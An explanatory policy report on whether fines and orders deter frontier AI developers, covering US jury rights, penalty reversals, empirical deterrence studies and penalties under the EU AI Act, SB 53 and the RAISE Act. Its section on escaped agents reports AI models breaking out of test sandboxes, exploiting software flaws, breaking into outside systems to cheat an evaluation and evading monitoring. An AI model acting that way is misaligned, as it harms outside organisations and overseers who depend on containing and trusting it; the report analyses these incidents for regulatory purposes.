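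On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one, but only because a company doesn't have to obey an FCC order to pay a penalty. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and the case goes to a new trial before a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. Meanwhile the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The carriers had assumed that they had to pay, and the court didn't decide whether that entitles them to a refund, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026).

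If Congress created a federal AI regulator, it could copy the FCC's procedure and be fairly confident that the courts would accept it, but the procedure would delay payment. Suppose the regulator orders a developer to pay $1 billion, the Justice Department sues four years later and a jury agrees two years after that. Without interest, the penalty costs the developer $564 million in today's money at a 10% discount rate. The procedure is better than the Irish position only if the Justice Department moves quickly, and the department might never sue. It has its own priorities and a limited number of lawyers, and it may be more exposed to political pressure than a specialist agency.

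The Congressional Research Service describes two alternatives. Congress could let the company choose between the agency's own judges and a federal court, so that a company that picks the agency gives up a jury trial. Or it could let the regulator's lawyers sue in federal court themselves. The second option looks better for deterrence, because the case can start as soon as the investigation ends and doesn't depend on another department. But it can still be slow, since the SEC, which can sue in its own name, needed more than three and a half years to get a penalty against Ripple.

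An AI regulator arguably wouldn't need a jury. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed an agency to penalise employers without one for breaking new workplace safety rules, because those rules had no real equivalent in the common law. A duty to run specified tests before releasing a model looks similar, but a duty to take reasonable care is much closer to negligence, which juries have decided for centuries. *Jarkesy* also called for caution with the public rights exception, so Congress would take a risk by relying on this argument.

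Jury rights are less of an obstacle to orders that don't involve money. Courts traditionally issued injunctions without juries, so a power to halt a release raises different legal questions from a power to fine. The Seventh Amendment also doesn't bind the states, which can set their own procedures for state AI laws, subject to their own constitutions.

### When the government changes its mind

Regulators sometimes reduce or cancel their own penalties even though no court has found anything wrong with them. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, ordered the money transfer company Wise to pay a penalty of about $2 million. In May, under new leadership, the CFPB lowered the penalty to about $45,000, a retention ratio of 2%. In July it cancelled a November 2024 order requiring Navy Federal Credit Union to refund more than $80 million in overdraft fees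 and pay a $15 million penalty.

The CFPB also abandoned lawsuits, including one filed six weeks earlier that accused Capital One of depriving customers of more than $2 billion in interest. The SEC dismissed seven cryptocurrency cases between February and May 2025, among them those against Coinbase and Binance. No court had set a penalty in these cases, so dropping them lowers the chance of a penalty but not the retention ratio.

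Companies that had settled early did worse than those that fought. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken paid $30 million in 2023 to settle one SEC case and contested a second, which the SEC dropped in March 2025. The SEC's new leadership also criticised the $2.3 billion in penalties that the agency had imposed since the 2022 fiscal year for poor record-keeping, including over private messaging. The SEC now regards those cases as a misreading of the law, after some banks had promptly paid their penalties.

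A president can go further and pardon the offender. HDR Global Trading, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. A judge fined it $100 million in January 2025, and President Trump pardoned the company and its three founders ten weeks later. A pardon cancels any unpaid part of a fine, but it can't by itself return money that has already reached the Treasury. BitMEX had also settled with two civil regulators in 2021 for up to $100 million. Pardons of companies are extremely rare, so this case is weak evidence of how often one might happen again.

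Political risk makes delay more valuable to a violator. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the government drops a pending penalty. The penalty would then have a 59% chance of surviving five years, which would reduce the expected penalty in the earlier example from €93 million to about €55 million. The 10% is illustrative. The true figure would depend on the company, the law and the next election, and might be higher for a developer with friends in government than for one that has fallen out with it.

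A new administration can also pursue conduct that its predecessor ignored, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. It can't easily revive a case like Coinbase's, which the SEC dismissed on terms that bar it from suing again over the same claims. Final court judgments are harder to undo than regulators' own orders, as Ripple found when it tried to recover its $75 million.

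### Tax

US law prevents a company from deducting a fine from its taxable profit as it would a normal cost, which could make the fine much cheaper. Since 2017, the ban has generally covered anything a company pays to a government, or at a government's direction, over a violation or suspected violation of the law. The main exception is for restitution to victims and the cost of coming into compliance. The settlement or court order must identify the payment as one of these, and the company must be able to show that it was.

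The label on a payment affects its cost to the company because restitution can be tax-deductible, while penalties generally are not. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, $100 million in deductible restitution costs a profitable company $79 million after tax, while a $100 million penalty costs the full amount. A company might accept a larger total in a settlement if more of it counts as restitution. The regulator can then announce a bigger number and victims get more money, but taxpayers cover part of the cost. British law also generally treats fines as non-deductible, while compensation to customers can be deductible.

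Because fines are not deductible, an expected penalty deters slightly more than the earlier calculations suggest. A company pays tax on what it earns from a violation, so at a 21% rate an extra $118 million in profit is worth $93 million after tax. An expected penalty of $93 million that it can't deduct would cancel out that gain. The effect is weaker for a developer that is making losses and paying no tax, since it keeps the full $118 million for now.

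## Studies of how firms respond to penalties

The calculations so far assume that a company responds to the amount it expects to pay, so a court that halves a fine also halves the threat. Economists have tested how companies actually respond, mostly by studying factories, workplaces and banks. There are too few frontier developers, and they have received too few fines, for a similar test. The evidence therefore comes from companies that faced much smaller fines for much more routine violations. In several of these studies, the size of the fine mattered surprisingly little.

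### Paper mills: having a fine matters more than its size

Large paper mills in the United States have to report their water pollution every month, so researchers can see violations that no regulator acted on. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses reports from 217 mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills recorded 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

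In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two thirds across the state. Mills that weren't fined improved almost as much as the one that was. Shimshack and Ward think a fine shows every mill in the state that the regulator is willing to impose one. In the earlier formula, this raises the mills' estimate of p, the chance of a penalty. The effect shrank to about 27% in the second year. Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

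The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. On that estimate, doubling every fine would cut violations by about 7%, and halving every fine would increase them by about 8%. If frontier developers responded to fines as paper mills did, a retention ratio of 50% would weaken deterrence only slightly, as long as the regulator kept imposing fines.

That condition is doubtful, and the 0.11% figure is less reliable than the two-thirds figure. Shimshack and Ward assumed a logarithmic relationship between fines and violations, under which the first dollars of a fine always have the most effect. Twenty-four fines are too few to test that assumption properly. The fines were also tiny for this subject, and we can infer little about the effect of going from €1 billion to €2 billion from the effect of going from $48,000 to $96,000.

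The main result could also overstate the effect of fines, because regulators may tend to impose them after an unusually bad spell, when violations would fall somewhat anyway. The mills also report their own pollution, and a fine might make them lie more rather than pollute less. To check for this, Shimshack and Ward compared reports from months with and without an inspector on site, and found no significant difference. But employees who falsified these reports risked prison, so the mills' honesty may not carry over to a developer reporting its own test results under a weaker law.

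Companies also differ in how they respond to enforcement. *When and why do plants comply?*, a study of air pollution at 116 American paper mills between 1979 and 1990, found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. A frontier developer is more like these larger firms, so inspections might have little effect on it without the prospect of further action.

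Workplace safety research has produced similar findings. A systematic review by the Institute for Work and Health, reported in Claims Journal (2015), found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but mixed evidence that the general threat of an inspection does.

### Publicity without a bigger fine

A fine usually brings bad publicity, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed a company's behaviour. A policy at the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, helps to separate them. In 2009 its regional offices adopted common rules for issuing a press release when the penalties from an inspection came to at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A company with a $39,000 penalty and one with a $41,000 penalty had probably committed similar violations, but where the threshold was $40,000, only the second was likely to appear in the local newspaper.

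*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared the areas around companies whose fines fell just above and just below the cutoff for a press release. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. They also had fewer injuries, which matters because a company can sometimes satisfy an inspector without making anyone safer. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

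The figure of 210 is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier draft of the same paper, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative figure of at least 40. Either number is large for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year.

Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their workers would react. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that workplaces improved in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones. Publicity apparently works when somebody can use it to put pressure on the company. AI researchers have some leverage of this kind, because a rival would readily hire many of them, but it is unclear whether they would use it over a safety violation.

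The local setting limits the comparison with frontier developers. OSHA's press releases reached many managers who had probably never thought much about the agency. A frontier developer already employs people to follow regulators, and newspapers around the world would report a large fine against it even without a press release. Additional publicity could therefore have a much smaller effect.

### Making repeat violations more expensive

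US air pollution law treats persistent offenders more harshly. After a serious violation, or several smaller ones, the Environmental Protection Agency can classify a plant as a high-priority violator, which means more inspections and higher fines until it fixes the problem. Because of this status, a Texas oil refinery received double the usual fine for a small release. It lost the status only after investing in better equipment.

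Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this escalation achieves. They built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in cleaner technology by weighing the cost against the fines and inspections it expects. They fitted the model to plants' decisions from 2007 to 2013, using more than 2.5 million quarterly records, and then simulated a system without escalation. In the simulation, pollution damage rose by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage from rising, the regulator would have had to impose more than six times as much in fines.

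If this is right, the schedule of fines can matter more than the total. Escalating fines fall mostly on plants that keep violating the rules, so those plants can save a lot of money by fixing their equipment, even when the average fine is low. They would save less if repeat offenders paid the same fines as other plants. Blundell and colleagues also estimated in a 2019 draft that, apart from any fines, plants disliked three months of high-priority violator status as much as a $10,900 fine.

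These results come from simulations, not from a regulator actually ending escalation. The 2019 draft had put the increase in pollution damage at 267%, so the result clearly depends on the details of the model. It is still plausible that damage would rise without escalation. A regulator would have many chances to escalate penalties against a developer that releases several models a year, but escalation is no use against a first violation that causes a disaster.

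### What shareholders lose

A company can lose far more from an announced violation than the fine. Researchers measure this loss with a method called an event study. They estimate how the company's shares would normally have moved with the market on the days when news of the violation came out, and attribute any extra fall to the announcement. They then subtract fines and other legal costs. The remainder is the reputational loss, which is the future profit that investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will treat it less favourably.

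*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. At that rate, a company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million. About $93 million would correct a share price that false accounts had inflated, and $33 million would reflect expected legal penalties. The other $253 million, more than 7.5 times the expected legal penalties, would be lost reputation.

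That last figure also includes anything the researchers failed to measure. They could study only companies that got caught, so they couldn't tell whether the threat of such losses had deterred any others. The 585 companies they studied apparently weren't deterred by it, or didn't expect to be caught.

Another drawback of accounting cases is that the news often emerges over several years. Britain offered a cleaner test because, until about 2011, its financial regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty, so investors learned everything on one day. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 cases from 2001 to early 2011. They removed cases that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked, or had other complications, which left 40.

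Shares fell by 1.68% on average over three days, but the size of the fall differed sharply depending on whether the victims were the company's own customers or investors, or outsiders.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Average fine, as a share of company value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Average compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
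| Change after subtracting payments | −2.31% | +0.43% (not significant) |

Companies that harmed outsiders paid larger fines, yet their shares didn't fall. The size of the payment didn't predict the reputational loss either, so investors apparently didn't take a bigger fine as a sign of a more serious problem.

Armour and colleagues put the average reputational loss at nearly nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and the compensation companies had to pay combined. Even the lower multiple is a large additional penalty that no appeal court can reduce.

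### Why harm to outsiders costs less

Customers who learn that a bank mis-sold insurance have a reason to leave, because the bank might cheat them next, but those who learn that it failed to check for money laundering still get the same service as before. The people harmed by the laundered money were never the bank's customers, so they have no business to take away. Armour and colleagues note that earlier American studies had found the same pattern.

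The same logic could apply to AI accidents. Businesses can cancel their contracts if a model leaks their confidential files. But if a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are probably not the developer's customers. A law firm that uses the model to draft contracts might be horrified but keep paying for it, particularly if it is the best one available. Many of the accidents that people fear most from frontier models would harm people who aren't the developer's customers, so the market penalties for those accidents may be the smallest.

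Fines and damages would then have to provide most of the deterrence. Writing for VoxEU, an economics site, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to third parties. Their figures give a rough idea of how much greater. In cases involving customers or investors, shareholders lost an average of 2.62% of the company's value in total. For a fine alone to cost shareholders as much in a case involving third parties, it would have to be about 14 times the average fine of 0.19%.

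I would be wrong to treat the zero as a law of nature, however.

The 14 British cases involved matters such as money laundering controls and late trading reports, not deaths. After BP's oil rig disaster killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the company's fuel sales and margins fell significantly in the following weeks, according to research cited by Johnson, even though most of the victims were not BP's customers. A shocking enough AI accident could have a similar effect, or persuade businesses that the model isn't safe for them either.

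### Privacy fines and later appeals

Privacy violations usually harm a company's own users, so the theory predicts a reputational loss. In *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues examined 25 fines that regulators announced in 2019. Shares fell by about 1% over four days, but the effect had disappeared by the tenth day. The researchers tested ten periods and focused on the one with the largest fall, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

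They also estimated that the average loss in market value was nearly 29,000 times the fine, but this number is close to meaningless. The average fine was about €17 million and the average loss about €1.2 billion, a ratio of roughly 70. Google was fined €50 million, and a €19 billion fall in its parent company's value accounts for much of the average loss. A company that size can gain or lose billions in a few days for reasons unrelated to privacy.

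Ford and colleagues found that successful appeals had no significant effect on companies' market value, though they had only four cases, too few to show much. *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) examined European competition cases from 1990 to 2014 and found that European Commission decisions significantly reduced companies' market value, while court rulings did not. Investors may have already guessed how the appeals would go. They may also care more about the finding against the company, and the changes to the business that come with it, than about the fine.

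Reputational loss can considerably increase the expected penalty. In the earlier estimate, a €1 billion fine with a one-in-five chance of being imposed had an expected cost of about €93 million after appeals and delay. If the announcement would also cost the company €500 million in lost business, the same one-in-five chance adds €100 million to the expected cost of the violation. That is more than the fine contributes, because the loss comes at once and no court reduces it. If the victims are outsiders and customers don't react, the total stays at €93 million.

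Share prices don't measure whether companies protect people's data any better. The University of East Anglia reports that companies subject to the GDPR invested more in data protection than other companies and were less likely to suffer data breaches. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck visited the same 525 popular websites from ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to tracking companies when visited from Germany or Spain than when visited from outside the EU.

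Both results suggest that the law changed conduct, but neither isolates the effect of fines. The EU has strict consent rules as well as active regulators, and a website might follow the rules without considering penalties. The tracking study does show that companies can behave well in one place and not in another. AI developers can do the same by withholding a feature from European users while offering it elsewhere.

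### When a small fine becomes a price

A fine can increase the conduct it is supposed to prevent. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Four weeks into the study, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then worth about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The four centres without a fine had no similar increase.

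Becker's theory can explain why a small fine might fail, but not why it would increase lateness. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents hadn't known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was $3.

The second explanation may help to reconcile the day-care findings with those on paper mills, where violations fell after fines sometimes as low as $500. A mill that saw its neighbour pay could reasonably expect larger fines if it kept violating the rules, whereas the parents knew exactly what the next late collection would cost. A regulator that settles every case at a predictable discount could have the same problem as the day-care centres, especially if its fines don't rise for repeat offenders.

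The behaviour of parents at ten day-care centres is weak evidence about frontier developers. But developers' safety promises depend partly on staff who see testing as a duty. If managers start talking about a skipped test as a €20 million expense, some of that sense of duty might disappear, and it might not return when the fine goes up.

### Orders that changed AI products

The clearest changes to AI products have followed orders and requests to stop, rather than fines. At the end of March 2023, Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The regulator then listed the changes it wanted. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with more information about how OpenAI used personal data, a form for Europeans to object to its use in training, and an age check for Italian users. OpenAI had made these changes almost three years before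 a court annulled its €15 million fine.

OpenAI did what the Garante required for it to return to the Italian market, but apparently felt less urgency about the rest of the order. It failed to carry out the public information campaign, which was due in May, after the service had reopened. That failure later accounted for €5.68 million of its fine.

Ireland's regulator, the DPC, got similar results from Meta without a formal order. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after the DPC asked it to. It went ahead almost a year later, in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier way for users to object.

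In August 2024 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made the undertaking permanent in September, and the DPC ended the court case without a fine. The wider dispute continued, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into the use of European posts to train Grok.

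Unlike a fine, an order to stop starts costing a company money immediately. If the order closes a product that earns a developer €4 million a day, a four-week closure costs €112 million, more than the €93 million expected penalty in the earlier example. The developer can also end the loss by complying, whereas complying doesn't cancel a fine it already owes. The formal orders in the paper mill study may have had no detectable effect because they generally told a mill to follow the rules while it kept running.

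But an order does less to prevent the first violation. A developer that expects only an instruction to stop can release a model, keep what it earns in the meantime and make changes if a regulator objects. That may be tolerable for a missing privacy notice, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that could cause serious harm in its first week, or one whose weights anyone can download and keep. A power to restrict a model, which the EU's AI Act also provides, is most useful if the regulator can use it before release.

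Orders also harm people who did nothing wrong. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries during the ChatGPT block. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to get around internet blocks increased at the same time, so the order kept out fewer users than it appeared to.

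Three cases can't show how often orders work. People remember these because the companies gave way, and there may be requests that companies quietly refused. It's also unclear whether complaints from privacy groups alone would have made Meta pause, because there is no comparable company that the DPC left alone. The Italian case is the strongest evidence that an order caused a company to act, because OpenAI blocked only Italy, straight after the Italian regulator acted. But OpenAI may have obeyed partly to avoid a large fine, so the effect of the order can't be entirely separated from the effect of fines.

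## Penalties in the laws that now bind frontier AI developers

Italy's 2023 order to OpenAI relied on a privacy law written years before ChatGPT existed. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models, with very different penalties. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $900 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

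### The EU's 3% cap

The EU's AI Act sets rules for all general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for the most capable, which it classes as having systemic risk. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

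Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules for these models, giving misleading answers to an information request, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a request to fix or withdraw a model.

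The AI Act caps fines under its rules for general-purpose AI models at 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days of sales. The cap is 4% under the GDPR and 10% in competition law, and the AI Act allows 7% for banned practices such as manipulative systems. If caps followed expected harm, the maximum fine for ignoring a risk of catastrophe would hardly be less than half the maximum for a manipulative app.

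The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For example, a lab that had raised €2 billion from investors but sold nothing could build a very dangerous model and be fined at most €15 million, less than 1% of the money it had raised.

For a fast-growing developer, delay could increase the maximum fine. In competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, not the one before the violation. If the courts read Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, the cap will rise from €300 million to €1.2 billion for a developer whose turnover grows from €10 billion to €40 billion during a three-year investigation. Discounted at 10% a year, the later cap is still worth about €900 million at the start of the investigation. The Commission would still have to justify a fine that large for something the company did when it was much smaller.

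### From suspicion to fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can question a developer and test its models before formally opening a case. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It can also make the developer turn off any logs that would reveal what the testers are doing.

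Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file.

Twenty-one days is a short time to answer a technical case about model safety. The Commission can allow longer and would be wise to, since half of its antitrust defeats in the study of the Vestager years were on purely procedural grounds.

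The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to an outer limit of ten. The clock stops while the EU courts are reviewing a fine. For a violation that ended in July 2026, the deadline could move like this:

| What happens | Deadline for a fine |
|---|---|
| The violation ends in July 2026 | July 2031 |
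| The Commission requests information in October 2026 | October 2031 |
| It opens a case in January 2030 | January 2035 |
| It requests more information in 2034 | July 2036 (the outer limit) |
| It imposes a fine, which the courts annul after six years | July 2042 |

A developer therefore can't expect to escape a fine by dragging out the investigation, and if a court annuls the fine, the Commission still has time to impose a new one, as it did with Intel.

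The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if evidence appears to show a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A developer might challenge this power in court. It appears in a regulation that the Commission adopted itself, and Article 101 calls only for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for the Commission's proceedings, which arguably don't include keeping a product off the market. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict or withdraw models, so interim measures only let it use that power sooner. Until a court rules, the threat is probably weaker than the regulation's text suggests.

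### Old weaknesses and a new enforcer

Some of the problems that undid earlier fines could recur under the AI Act. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which Luxembourg's regulator failed to do when it fined Amazon. It must also keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and take into account any commitments the developer made under an EU code of practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

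The main change is that only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under these rules. A provider therefore can't argue that the wrong country's regulator imposed the fine, which is how OpenAI got its Italian fine annulled. An appeal also doesn't automatically suspend payment, whereas in Ireland it does.

With a single enforcer, nobody else can step in if it is slow, short of staff or reluctant to confront American companies. WhatsApp's Irish fine rose because other regulators objected to the original proposal. Under the AI Act, national authorities help police other AI systems, but they can't impose an Article 101 fine.

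### The first requests for information

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in a parliamentary answer that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The office can also appoint outside experts, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it.

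Forty people can't watch every test at every developer. The office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best chance of learning that a developer quietly skipped a test.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The August date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen described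 the Commission's first use of its new powers that week.

The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Such a fine would be fairly easy to defend on appeal, because the Commission would need to prove only that the answer was missing or wrong and that the developer was at fault.

### The escaped agents

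Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the AI Office's first serious test. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a secure environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. A Claude model made by Anthropic also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

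The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The independent researchers who revealed that incident in September said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

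It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident, because the Act leaves the threshold for a serious incident vague. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. A developer that reports only its worst incidents may therefore be complying with the law, so a fine for not reporting the others is hard to justify unless the Commission first clarifies the threshold.

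Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests were public by 9 October, when Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them. That day, the Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on loss of control. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether their models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

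*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also note in their letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

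The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It hadn't taken the first formal step towards a fine, although news reports have called this an investigation for months.

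If the case takes as long as the average competition case, a decision will come in early 2031. The Commission has been quicker under some newer laws. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, thirteen months after opening those cases. Apple's fine was about 0.1% of its turnover, though the law allows up to 10%, so a 3% cap is a poor guide to the fine a developer would get.

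The Commission would also have to prove fault. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant its models to attack Hugging Face, so the case would depend on negligence. The RubyGems episode could help if the Commission can show that OpenAI knew in May that its agents were probing outside systems, because the company would then struggle to call the July escape unforeseeable.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

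The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it does in October, but Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

The defence relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Both escapes happened during tests. The exemption is meant to spare researchers a full compliance programme when they try out an idea that may never become a product.

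The strongest reply to the view that everything before release is exempt comes from Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If that view were right, the word "development" would add very little. A developer could answer that the word refers to further work on models already for sale.

That answer might not help OpenAI. Stan reports that one of the escaped models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, a July test of it was not "prior to" release, though OpenAI might say it was testing a different version.

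Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exemption ends when a company starts using a model internally, even if no customer can buy it. On this reading, the law would cover a model that writes a developer's code for months before release, though it might not cover one that has only been tested in a sealed environment.

Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Neither company intended its agents to leave the laboratory, so the exclusion may not apply, even though an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world.

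The Commission seems to have the better argument for models already on the market, but a much weaker one for models that no one has used outside a test. If the courts accept the broad exemption, developers would still face EU fines for what their models do to customers, but they would have no chance of being fined for letting an unreleased model escape, even if the 3% cap were raised.

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August, or that a company misled it in the autumn.

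### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents.

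The state Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish or report required information, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty, but employees can sue if their company punishes them for raising certain safety concerns.

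A $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, and about 18 minutes for one with $30 billion a year. The total could be much higher if a court counted each misleading statement or skipped safeguard as a separate violation, but a hundred violations would still cost the larger developer at most $100 million.

California's law is clearer than the EU's about models used inside the company, because it requires the developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use. But it defines a reportable incident more narrowly, counting loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except during tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it in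 California.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. California doesn't appear to have imposed any penalty under the law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53. The state's Attorney General can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private parties can't sue under the act. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Blundell and colleagues' findings on escalating fines for air pollution suggest that the higher maximum for repeat violations is an improvement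 on SB 53, but a developer with billions in revenue would barely notice the difference.

### Caps that shrank before the laws passed

Both states had considered much larger penalties. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, tied the maximum penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

| Bill | Earlier maximum | Maximum in the law |
|---|---|---|
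| SB 1047 (California) | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% for later violations | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California) | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

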